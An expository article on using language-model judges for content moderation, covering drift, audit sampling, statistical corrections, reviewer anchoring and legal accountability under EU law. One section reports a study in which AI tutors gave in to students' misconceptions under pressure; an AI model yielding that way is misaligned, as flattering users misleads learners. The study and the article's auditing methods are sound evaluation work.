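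Many companies have both a short public rule and a longer internal description for the people or models that apply it. If engineers revise the internal description until the judge scores well, the boundary can move while the public rule stays the same for years.

Such revisions are hard to detect because agreement and the judge's score both rise, even if the new wording has replaced the rule. As with any rewritten rule, the way to check them is to see whether items with settled labels still get the same labels.

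The choice of items that prompt clarifications can also push the policy's wording in one direction. At Pinterest, experts study widely viewed items that the judge flags in several consecutive daily samples. According to Dobi and colleagues, they then decide whether each item shows an ambiguity in the policy, a new kind of threat or a mistake by the judge. An ambiguity leads to clearer policy text and a revised prompt.

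This puts people in charge of the difficult cases that the judge flags, but an ambiguous item that it always permits never reaches this review. If most clarifications begin with a complaint that the judge was too strict, the policy could slowly become more lenient. Pinterest also has people review a random sample that includes permitted items. This should limit the effect, though the sample will seldom contain rare mistakes.

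### Classifiers retrained on earlier labels

Drift can also build up across generations of classifiers. Suppose a panel labels 60% of self-mocking comments as violations, and a company trains a classifier that cannot tell those comments from the other 40%. Since "violates" is the more likely label for any such comment, the classifier removes them all. If the company then trains a successor on these decisions, the training data will contain no self-mocking comments labeled as allowed.

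Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose each new classifier gives the same label as the previous one on 98% of boundary cases, and the other 2% all change from "does not violate" to "violates". After ten rounds, the share of boundary cases labelled as violations has risen by 20 points. If the company tests each classifier only against its predecessor's labels, it sees 98% agreement every time. Testing the tenth new classifier against the original would show 80% agreement.

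Fresh expert labels can stop the accumulation. If enough of them enter each round to undo a fifth of the existing gap, and retraining then adds 2 points, the gap after each round is

new gap = 0.8 × old gap + 2.

It levels off at 10 points instead of growing indefinitely. Real classifiers will not follow the equation exactly, but the equation shows why even a modest supply of outside labels can matter.

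Retraining a classifier on an amended rule about slurs could also make it worse at applying an unchanged rule about threats. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of what it had learned as it adapts to new material. The classifier's overall score might still rise, so a company needs to report results on the unchanged rules separately.

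Selecting training examples may also favour the model's existing judgments. The trade publication PPC Land described a 2025 paper from Meta, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, in which a model labelled 677 examples several times each. On 76 of them, every attempt contradicted the reference label. Leaving these out of training improved the final classifier. Some of the 76 may have had wrong labels. Others may have been cases where policy experts applied the rule in a way the model did not, and a company that drops such cases in every round loses the chance to train the model on the experts' interpretation.

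How much this happens in practice is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained models on that data and then graded those models with Perspective. Developers also used Perspective to filter language models' training text. But Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their claim of a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence, and they did not measure drift.

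Classifiers trained on a single round of model-generated labels often perform well. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* mentions a dataset of more than 48,000 media-bias labels chosen by majority vote of three models. Classifiers trained on it did about as well as those trained on expert labels. None of these sources follows a deployed moderation classifier through several rounds of retraining on its predecessors' labels, which would be necessary to tell whether a labeling pattern is harmless or serious.

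### How Pinterest tests for drift

Because Pinterest's experts relabel the golden set after an amendment, the company can separate the amendment's effect from drift. Suppose they relabel 1,000 items:

| | New text: violates | New text: does not violate |
|---|---|---|
| Old text: violates | 450 | 10 |
| Old text: does not violate | 60 | 480 |

The amendment changed 70 labels. If the judge, given the new text, changes its labels on 120 items, including 65 of those 70, the amendment does not explain the other 55 changes. Some of the 55 may be old mistakes that the judge has corrected, and the rest are new mistakes. Pinterest scores the judge only against the new labels. This measures how well the judge applies the current policy but does not by itself explain those 55 changes.

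The comparison assumes that the experts' standards have not changed. An expert who has become stricter since the first labelling will attribute that strictness to the new text. Asking a few experts to relabel some items under the old text, without showing them the old labels, would show whether their standards have changed.

Between amendments, Pinterest runs two other tests. The first reruns the same model and prompt on a frozen version of the golden set, so a significant change in the score points to a technical fault, an altered software component or randomness in the model. The test would also reveal an unannounced update by a provider.

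The second test uses the newest items in the golden set. If the judge does worse on them than on older ones, users may be posting content that is new to the judge, so Pinterest investigates and may update the prompt. But a lower score doesn't prove this, because Pinterest chooses new items for being unlike the old ones, and they may be harder even when what users post hasn't changed. Any prompt written to handle the new items also needs testing on the frozen set, in case it changes labels that were already right.

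Dobi and colleagues also report that Pinterest fixes the model version where the provider allows it, tests every model update on the golden set, and stores the versions of the model, prompt and policy with each day's labels. When a definition changes, Pinterest periodically relabels older samples so the figures remain comparable.

### A small error and a large false trend

A judge can pass these tests and still distort a measurement of rare violations. Take a policy that 0.1% of views violate, and a judge that catches 90% of violations with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of every million views:

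| | True detections | False detections | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 900 | 999 | 0.19% |
| After the false positive rate doubles to 0.2% | 900 | 1,998 | 0.29% |

The measured rate rises by 53%, even though users see the same content. The update would be hard to detect with a golden set of 500 permitted items, because the judge would wrongly flag, on average, half an item before the update and one item after it.

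A far smaller change could set off an alarm. Pinterest alerts staff when a weekly change exceeds the smallest one it can reliably detect, between 5% and 6.5% of the usual level in its three published examples. If the false positive rate in the table rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, or one extra mistake in 10,000 permitted views, the measured rate would rise by 5.3%, which could look like a real increase in violations.

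Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect. It relabels the same sample and sends experts the flagged items that contribute most to the estimate. If the judge caused the rise, Pinterest re-estimates the judge's error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days.

The correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It rearranges the equation for measured prevalence. If m is the measured rate, and r and f are again the share of violations caught and the false positive rate, the true rate is

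θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

Before the update, this is (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, or 0.1%. After the update, it is still 0.1% when calculated with the new false positive rate.

The formula needs current values of r and f. If the company kept using the old false positive rate after the update, the corrected figure would jump from 0.10% to 0.21%. This false trend would be bigger than the one in the uncorrected figures, because the correction would remove the old false detections but none of the new ones.

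The error rates must also apply to the content being measured, so a golden set full of difficult items is a poor source for them. If the judge makes more mistakes on popular posts, those mistakes should count for more, because prevalence is a share of views. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate r and f from items drawn the same way as the daily sample.

A very low false positive rate is hard to estimate accurately, and a poor estimate can make the corrected result impossible. If the measured rate is 0.19% and the estimated false positive rate is 0.2%, the formula gives a negative number of violations. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias becomes large enough to be mistaken for a trend. In the example, the false positive rate is already more than half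 the measured rate.

The corrected rate also depends on the quality of the expert labels used to estimate r and f. It estimates how many views would violate the policy as the experts read it. It cannot identify which of the 1,899 detections were wrong, so it is useful for a dashboard but does not help someone whose post the judge has removed.

### People drift too

A defender of model judges can reply that human labels were never stable either. Sunkavalli notes that research on essay marking has documented drift in human raters for decades. On a platform, human labeling can shift without a version number to record the change. Experienced reviewers leave, trainers explain a rule differently to the next group, and a team that has spent a month on abusive threads may start seeing abuse too readily.

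People can also be slow to adopt a change that the company does want. PPC Land reports that Meta's expert reviewers need about two months of training to reach the required standard, and Tian and colleagues contrast retraining a global workforce with editing a prompt, which an engineer can do in seconds. Some reviewers may still be applying the old rule for weeks after an amendment.

Human reviewers drift too, so it is unfair to compare model judges with a workforce that never changes. But hundreds of reviewers are unlikely to change their minds overnight, and if some become stricter while others relax, the changes partly cancel. A model update applies to every item at once. On one set of English essays that Sunkavalli examined, two trained human markers differed in average strictness by about 1% of the scale, while the most and least severe models were 15% to 33% apart.

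Model drift is easier to investigate than drift among human reviewers if the old model still exists, because a company can run last year's open-weight judge on today's posts. Hosted models may become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, and Perspective API will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare new tools with it.

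The experts whose labels serve as the fixed reference also drift. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) describes nine software practitioners who graded a language model's answers and built automatic checks from their grades. As they graded more answers, they added criteria and changed what existing ones meant, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Several wanted to go back and change earlier grades. The practitioners were working out their own standards in a session of about an hour, which is closer to writing a policy than to applying one. Trained reviewers with a settled rulebook would probably change less.

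Moderators may come to understand their own rule better as they see more cases. A subreddit's moderators might read fifty self-mocking comments and come to think that the racism rule should allow them. But the first few comments in their golden set will still have the old labels. Until the moderators relabel those comments, a judge that follows the new reading will lose points on them, and the moderators' change of mind will look like drift in the judge.

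## How many human labels are needed, and on which cases

Every check on a model judge depends on human labels, which cost far more than model labels. A company whose models label a million items a day might be able to pay for only a few hundred human reviews, so the items it chooses for review determine which of the models' errors it can find.

The company could escalate items to a person when its panel of models splits. It could instead have people relabel an audit sample drawn at random from everything the models labelled. Or it could have people review every item in a high-stakes category, such as threats of violence.

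| Plan | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate split items | Errors on which the judges disagreed | Errors that all the judges share |
| Audit a random sample | How often the models err overall | Most individual errors, and rare kinds of error |
| Review all high-stakes items | Errors on those items | Errors on everything else, and high-stakes items that nobody recognised |

If the panel of model judges decides which items are high-stakes enough for human review, a coded threat that every judge reads as a joke never reaches a person. Having people review every post that users report as a threat would catch some of these, because users' reports don't depend on the panel.

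### Spending 300 reviews on 1,000 items

In the main test of Kohli's panel of nine judges, the majority vote was wrong on 280 of 1,000 sentence pairs. The judges split on 681 pairs, which contained 251 of the errors. Escalating only those pairs to human labelers would have missed the other 29 errors, which were among the 319 pairs on which all nine judges agreed.

If people reviewed every split pair and always gave the right answer, accuracy would rise from 72.0% to 97.1%. The 29 unanimous errors would remain. Their votes look the same as those for the 290 correct unanimous labels, so people could find these errors only by auditing unanimous pairs.

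All nine judges were also wrong on another 22 pairs, but escalation would have caught these because the task had three possible answers and the judges split between the two wrong ones. More errors could escape escalation under a content policy whose only labels are "violates" and "does not violate", because judges who are all wrong then always agree.

Reviewing 681 items out of 1,000 would hardly save any labour. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so a panel would probably split less often on ordinary traffic. But suppose the company faced these 1,000 items and could afford only 300 reviews, all of them correct:

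| Items reviewed | Errors corrected | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| 300 split | About 111 | The error rate on split items |
| 300 at random | About 84 | The overall error rate, to within about 4 points |
| 200 split and 100 unanimous | About 83 | The error rate in each group |

A company that only wanted clean labels for these 1,000 items would review the ones that split the panel. If it planned to use the panel on millions more, it should prefer the mixed plan, which corrects about 28 fewer errors but shows that roughly one in eleven unanimous labels is wrong.

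The mixed plan can also be used to estimate the total number of errors. Each reviewed split item represents 681 / 200 ≈ 3.4 items, and each reviewed unanimous item represents 3.19. Finding 74 errors among the split items and 9 among the unanimous ones therefore gives an estimate of about 252 + 29 = 281, almost exactly the true number.

Real reviewers make mistakes, especially on boundary cases. The panel already matched the most common answer among 100 people on 63% of the split pairs, so a reviewer who matched it less often would make the labels worse. Escalating an item to one hurried person may therefore not improve its label.

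### What two judges agreed to miss

An experiment with AI tutors shows how many errors judges can make even when they agree. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) used simulated students who stated a misconception and then pressed the tutor to accept it, for example by saying that their notes supported it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both tutors and judges. The judges decided whether each tutor gave in to the student in its final answer.

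The judges disagreed on 530 of 4,529 answers, and the researchers reviewed all 530. They decided that the tutor had given in on 520 and held firm on 10. They also reviewed a random sample of 100 answers on which the judges agreed. Both judges had passed all 98 usable answers in that sample, and the researchers overturned 10 of those passes.

That second number matters because the judges agreed so often. Their flag counts imply that both passed about 3,900 answers. If 10% of those were wrong, the judges together missed about 400 cases, compared with the 520 that their disagreements revealed. The tutors would then have given in about 23% of the time, rather than the study's headline 14%. The audit covered only 98 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 29%.

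The researchers could have learned more from the same number of reviews. In 98% of the disputes, they decided that the tutor had given in. After 100 disputes, they could have labelled the rest that way without review and spent the other 430 reviews on answers that both judges had passed. They would have mislabelled about 8 of the remaining disputes but found about 44 mistakes that both judges had made.

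### How large an audit has to be

An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the judge's error rate. If a judge is wrong on a share p of items, the chance that n random items contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. A judge with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass a 300-item audit without an error less than 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. By the rule of three, if n random items contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

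Finding a common error takes far fewer reviews than ruling out a rare one. About 9% of the nine judges' unanimous labels were wrong, so an audit of 30 of them would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one error. But to show that a judge's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a company needs to check its labels on 3,000 permitted items and find no mistakes. Pinterest can need that much precision when it measures rare violations.

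The rule covers only the items from which the company drew its sample. Suppose 2% of all posts are boundary cases, and the judge gets a quarter of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of passing an audit of 300 posts, only about six of which would be boundary cases. To learn how the judge handles boundary cases, a company has to sample them separately, perhaps from posts that a panel splits on, that users appeal or that resemble past disputes.

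### How Pinterest chooses items for people

Violations are rare, and Pinterest needs enough of them in its daily sample to measure them. It is therefore more likely to select items that have many views or that older safety models score as risky. To correct for this, it weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If an item's risk score makes it ten times as likely to be selected, the item counts for one tenth as much.

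Dobi and colleagues report that using risk scores in this way made violations 6 to 11 times more common in the sample than selecting by views alone did. In their simulation, a moderate preference for risky items narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but a very strong preference made it almost three times wider than the moderate one did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result.

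Human reviewers check a random part of this sample, and policy experts check influential positives, the flagged items that contribute most to a suspicious rise. The experts' review is high-stakes because it affects the accuracy of the measurement, not because the violations are severe, so they may see a mild violation with millions of views before a severe one with only ten views.

Labelling more items with the same judge would not replace these human checks. Dobi and colleagues note that a bigger sample does not make the measurement more convincing when labelling quality is the main problem.

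### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A company can estimate a rate, such as the share of its chatbot's answers that comply with a policy, without correcting every label the judge produces. It uses a small sample of human labels to estimate the judge's bias, then subtracts that bias from the judge's overall rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues published this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference.

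Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, set out how it works. Suppose a judge labels 100,000 answers and finds that 87% comply. People and the judge both label another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same traffic:

| | Judge: complies | Judge: does not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: complies | 415 | 35 | 450 |
| People: does not comply | 25 | 25 | 50 |
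| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

On these 500 answers, people find 90% compliance and the judge finds 88%, so the judge's figure is 2 points too low. Adding the difference to the judge's rate on the large sample gives

87% + (90% − 88%) = 89%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the 500 answers measure the judge's bias directly. Its precision depends on how well the judge's labels predict the human ones. Here the margin of error is about 3.0 points, worse than the 2.6 points from the 500 human labels alone. The judge disagrees with people on 60 of the 500 answers, which adds more noise than the extra 100,000 labels remove.

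The remedy is to take a weighted average of the two estimates, where the weight on the corrected figure depends on how closely the two sets of labels are correlated. In this example the best weight is 0.36, which gives 0.36 × 89% + 0.64 × 90% ≈ 89.6%. The margin falls to about 2.4 points. With the 100,000 model labels, the 500 human labels are as informative as 590 human labels would be alone.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models how often a judge catches violations and how often it raises false alarms, and allows both rates to differ between parts of the data. This shows more about where the judge goes wrong than a correction based on one average difference. It suits content policies, where a judge may be nearly perfect on clear items and unreliable on boundary cases, but each part of the data needs its own human labels.

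### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

The gain in the chatbot example is small because the judge is no better than the chatbot. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²).

They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model gets things right. The factor is then at most two, so the company still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge, however many model labels it collects. In the example, the judge agrees with people on 88% of answers and the chatbot complies on 90%, so the limit applies, and the actual factor is only 1.18.

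In experiments with a multiple-choice test and a chatbot comparison, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave a probability instead of a yes or no did somewhat better. These models are old, but the proof does not depend on which models a company uses. It also applies when a company wants to correct cheap human labels with expert ones.

If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit on label savings rises from two to four. Checking whether an answer follows a clear rule may be much easier than writing one that does, in which case a judge could save many human labels. The advantage is probably smaller in boundary cases, where the difficulty is deciding what the rule means, which is as hard for the judge as for the chatbot.

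Human labels are still needed after a judge has shown high agreement with people. A judge that agrees with people on 88% of answers could still overstate or understate compliance by up to 12 points. The bias could go in opposite directions for two chatbots, so the company could be sure which was better only if their measured rates were more than 24 points apart. Dorner and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions in the multiple-choice test, got the ranking of the ten best models badly wrong.

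These calculations all assume that the human labels are correct. Guerdan and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference usually takes one human rating per item as correct, even where several ratings would be reasonable. Suppose that 30 of the 50 answers that people labelled non-compliant could reasonably have been labelled compliant. A team that labelled all 30 compliant would have found 96% compliance instead of 90%. The margin of 2.4 points does not include this difference, and having the same team label 50,000 answers would not reduce the difference.

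### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

If several people label each item, a company can check whether the model agrees with the group as well as a person does, without treating any one label as the truth. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the left-out-rater comparison into a yes-or-no decision. Its test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

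Suppose three moderators label 100 comments. The test leaves out one moderator and compares, on each comment, how well the model and that moderator agree with the other two. Ties count for both. The model might do at least as well as the moderator on 85 comments, and the moderator at least as well as the model on 88, which puts the model 3 percentage points behind.

Because model labels are cheaper, the test allows the model to be slightly worse than a person. The suggested allowance is 10 points if the raters are crowd workers, 15 if they have some training and 20 if they are experts. A significance test checks whether the model's shortfall is reliably smaller than the allowance. With 100 comments, a model that falls 3 points short would probably pass against an expert but fail against a crowd worker. The test repeats this for each rater, with an adjustment for the repeated testing, and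 the model passes overall if it passes against at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the test with at least one prompt. On boundary cases, however, the group's opinion is a doubtful standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label, so if two of three moderators would remove every self-mocking comment, the ideal judge removes them all. The researchers suggest a variant of the test for tasks where minority opinions matter.

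Many platforms could not run this test, because different moderators handle different comments. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to that situation. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's and measures how much disagreement among the three changes. By default, the model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably below 10%.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, and none passed on a dataset of hate speech. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset had independent correct answers, so they could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations with at least human accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

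When people disagree a lot, even a good model is likely to fail the original test, because inconsistent raters make every comparison noisy. A useless model can pass the newer test, because the allowance grows with human disagreement. A model that guesses at random is in two of the three pairs in each group of raters, so it cuts their agreement by about two thirds. If human agreement, on a scale like kappa's, is only 0.05, the loss is about 0.03 and the allowance is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the model passes. At an agreement of 0.3, the loss is 0.2 and the allowance is only 0.07, so it fails. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, which could rule out a set made up entirely of boundary cases.

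A model can also pass overall while agreeing poorly with one group of people. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Neither test can detect an error that people and models share. If the moderators and the model all miss a coded threat, the model's agreement with the moderators still counts in its favor.

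### Letting the judge decline to answer

These tests approve or reject a model for a whole task, but a company could also trust it only on items where its confidence is high. Models tend to be overconfident, so labels with a stated confidence of 90% may be correct less than 90% of the time. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses human labels to determine how much confidence is enough.

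Suppose a company has 500 items with human labels and wants the judge labels it accepts to match the human majority at least 90% of the time. It starts by accepting only the judge's most confident answers and gradually lowers the confidence threshold. With 200 items accepted, the judge might disagree with the human majority on 8. The true disagreement rate is very probably below 7%, so the company can lower the threshold further. With 300 accepted and 27 disagreements, the observed rate is 9%, but the true rate could easily exceed 10%. The company therefore stops at the last threshold where the true rate was very probably below 10%.

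To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues show the judge examples of several people's labels, have it imitate each person and check how far the imitations agree. If a cheap judge is not confident enough, the item goes to a stronger one. In a test on summaries with a target of 90%, they used Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4 Turbo. The accepted labels met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. When they instead used GPT-4 Turbo alone and accepted every answer in which its confidence was at least 90%, the labels met the target in only 42% of runs.

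However, the three judges together accepted only 56% of the summaries. The method escalates only to other models, so a company would still need people to label the remaining 44%, or would have to leave them undecided. Jung and colleagues found that the judges tended to decline items that people also considered subjective. The guarantee would therefore often not cover boundary cases.

The guarantee also applies only to average agreement across the cases the judge accepts, so high agreement on clear cases can offset poor agreement on boundary cases. The method again treats the human majority as the truth, so a three-to-two vote counts as much as a unanimous one. If users start posting new kinds of content, the company has to reset the threshold with new human labels.

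### Reviewers who have seen the model's verdict

Human labels can correct a judge only if the judge has not influenced them. Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first may stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. For example, a reviewer who reads "violates: derogatory term for Europeans" before the europoor comment may look for reasons to agree or accept the verdict to save time.

Anchoring makes the judge look more accurate than it is. If reviewers who see the judge's verdicts notice only half of its errors, an audit of 300 items that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is below 2%, not 1%. Prediction-powered inference would be affected too, because the human sample would reveal only part of the judge's bias. The margin of error would not reflect this, and might even shrink as the human labels became more like the judge's.

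Seeing the judge's verdict could sway reviewers most on boundary cases, where they find both labels reasonable. Suppose reviewers working alone would remove half of 100 debatable comments, and the judge removes all of them. If the reviewers see the judge's verdicts and always defer to them when unsure, the audit will show 100% agreement, even though the judge removed 50 comments that the reviewers would have kept on their own.

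Hiding the judge's verdict may not be enough, because experts can infer it from the reason for the review. If they know that the queue contains only flagged items, they know that the judge labelled each one a violation. In the tutoring study, setting aside any disputes over the kind of failure, a disputed answer was one that at least one judge had flagged. The researchers decided against the tutor in 520 of 530 disputes. The stricter judge may have been right, but that result alone cannot show how much knowing about a dispute might sway a reviewer. Mixing disputed and undisputed items in one queue would remove this clue.

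Reviewers who don't see the model's reasons may miss something they don't know, such as the meaning of a new slang term. To get both an independent label and this information, a company can record the reviewer's own label first, then show the model's verdict and reasons and let the reviewer change the label. The company should measure the judge against the first label, though the second may be better for deciding what happens to the post.

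A company can also measure anchoring directly. It could assign the same 200 boundary cases to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and show the judge's verdict to only one group. If reviewers who see the verdict agree with the judge on 85% of the cases and the others agree on 65%, seeing the verdict raised agreement by 20 percentage points.

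## Who has the authority to settle a boundary case

Suppose a model judge passed every test a company could devise. It agreed with the policy experts as often as they agreed with one another, on both clear and boundary cases, and audits found no errors that it shared with other models. The company would then have little statistical reason to keep paying for human labels, except to check occasionally for drift. But it might still need people to decide what its policy means and to take responsibility for the results.

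### Applying a rule and deciding what it means

A moderator who removes a comment calling Europeans vermin is applying a rule whose meaning nobody disputes, but moderators who decide that the racism rule allows self-mockery are settling what members may post from then on. Tests are good at measuring how a model applies settled rules, because they compare its labels with labels people have already given. If nobody has decided whether the rule allows self-mockery, a test can show only that the model is good at predicting what the moderators would say.

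A model's prediction of how moderators would rule does not have the force of their decision. Even if a clerk could predict every ruling a court would make, the parties would still have to wait for the court, which might change its mind after hearing them. If the model's predictions always came true, waiting for the moderators would not change the outcome. But it would ensure that someone with the power to change the rule had considered the question, and members who disliked the answer would know whom to persuade.

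Someone with authority over a policy can also set aside its plain wording. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Tao Huang, 2024) describes a case in which Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up to review some of its decisions, agreed that the removal followed Facebook's rules but overturned it because it conflicted with Facebook's stated values and with human rights law. A model judge that applied the written rule perfectly would have removed the comment too.

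Giving a label is also different from being accountable for it. The writer of a removed comment may want an explanation, a second review and, if the removal was wrong, some remedy. A model can write the explanation and review the comment again, but it cannot amend the policy or pay compensation. The company can do both, whether a person or a model produced the label, so it can be accountable without having a person read every item. But someone at the company must have the power to reverse the model's decision and know enough about the case to use that power.

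### Reasons and a fair hearing

Huang argues that researchers have paid too much attention to whether language models moderate accurately. Accuracy has to be measured against a standard, which in practice is other people's labels. In the 20 years to June 2024, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases. At least one justice dissented in 26 of them, and seven were decided five to four.

Huang continues that platforms have great power over what people can say, but no constitution or election gives it to them, so they have to earn acceptance from the people they govern. In easy cases they can do so by being accurate, fast and open about how they work. In hard cases they cannot prove to the losing side that the decision was correct, so that side will accept it only if the platform gives good reasons and a fair chance to take part, which includes receiving notice, commenting and appealing.

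The Supreme Court figures exaggerate how often people disagree about the law, because the Court mostly hears contentious cases. But they also illustrate Huang's point about authority. A five-to-four ruling binds everyone as firmly as a unanimous one, while the same vote among nine model judges has no such standing, even if the models are just as good at reading the rule. The justices hold their office under a known procedure, they publish their reasons and dissents, and a later court can overrule them.

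Huang's evidence that reasons build acceptance is weaker. He cites a finding that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. They may have thought the decision was fair or just learned what to avoid.

The argument also does not favour people over models in general. In a revised version from 2025, Huang compares the moderators who might handle hard cases, rating experts "superior" at justifying decisions and both models and ordinary human moderators "medium". For user participation, Huang rates models and ordinary moderators "high" but experts only "medium", because there are too few experts to talk to everyone. These ratings are one scholar's judgments, not measurements, but in them the important difference is between experts and everyone else.

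Huang would therefore have experts decide hard cases and use models to find those cases, gather context, explain decisions and collect users' views. Dave Willner, one of CoPE's creators, has also suggested that models could explain policies and decisions to users, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*.

Two of these jobs, finding hard cases and explaining decisions, need care. Huang suggests finding hard cases by a model's low confidence or by its disagreement with a person. Low confidence will miss cases that a model confidently misreads, as panels of models often do. Huang also cites research in which models that might misunderstand a post could still write a good explanation once people had told them the outcome. Such a model could probably defend either removing the europoor comment or keeping it. If a moderator has made the decision,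 the comment's writer should get the moderator's reason, which a model can help to phrase.

Huang also argued that language models were too slow and expensive to take over easy cases. Events at Pinterest and Meta have since made that claim outdated, but the argument about hard cases does not depend on speed or price.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) is the law that deals most directly with these questions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, adds a rule about automated decisions of every kind.

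| Provision | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | A hosting service restricts a user's content or account as illegal or against its terms | Specific reasons for that user, and disclosure of any automation used in the decision |
| DSA, Article 20 | A user of an online platform complains about such a restriction, or about the platform's response to a report | A reasoned answer, under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automation alone |
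| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects on a person | No such decision unless an exception applies |

Suppose a large platform uses model judges to remove the europoor comment of a user in France. Under Article 17, the platform must tell the user which of its terms the comment broke and why, and that it used automation. It would struggle to do this honestly if the judges had voted to remove the comment but each possible ground had been rejected by most of them.

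The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decision on the complaint, but the wording doesn't specify how closely. A platform could have a moderator reread every disputed comment, or it could set up a process closer to a court's. Small companies are generally exempt.

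A duty to review complaints does not require staff to label posts by hand. If a model removes a million posts and 3% of the writers complain, staff must supervise 30,000 decisions, and the other 970,000 removals can stand without anyone having read the posts. If the model wrongly leaves a post up, staff need to look at it only if somebody reports it and then complains about the response.

Neither article covers the labels that do most to determine where a policy's boundary lies. Pinterest labels pictures to measure prevalence, and a company may use a panel's labels to train a classifier or as an answer key. These labels don't restrict anyone directly. A user can complain only once a classifier built on them removes a post, and then only about that post.

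The GDPR can apply to moderation because a post is often personal data. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) recognise that finding and removing illegal content may involve processing such data. Article 22 is a prohibition with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can demand human intervention.

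Closing an account that someone depends on for work probably affects them significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but removing one joke about body fat may not. Where the article does apply, lawyers can argue that the DSA supplies both the legal authorisation and the safeguards, including human supervision of complaints. On that reading, Article 22 does not require a person to check every removal.

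Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to a company that adds a person to approve whatever the model decides. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a company that produces automated credit scores, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score, if the lender's choice drew strongly on that score. The same reasoning could cover a model's label that a moderator almost always confirms.

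Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and other laws. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the proposal was still not law in October 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among EU governments appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament must also agree to a final text.

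Some kinds of content have stricter rules. The EU's copyright directive gives users a right to human review when they complain that a platform has wrongly blocked an upload, and its regulation on terrorist content calls for human oversight of automated tools. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't list content moderation among them.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

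When Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models to enforce its rules, the Oversight Board welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations. It also warned that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and called for independent oversight of the transition.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an inquiry that the Board opened on 1 October and plans to conclude with a report giving guidance to all companies. The Board asked the public how models compare with existing systems, which cases companies should send to people, how users should be able to appeal, and how outsiders could test and audit the models.

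Authority depends most on which cases go to people. A company that has its model escalate only low-confidence cases lets the model determine which boundary cases experts see. The Board can examine this at Meta because it has had early access to the company's new system. That access is confidential, so readers may be unable to check some of the report's evidence.

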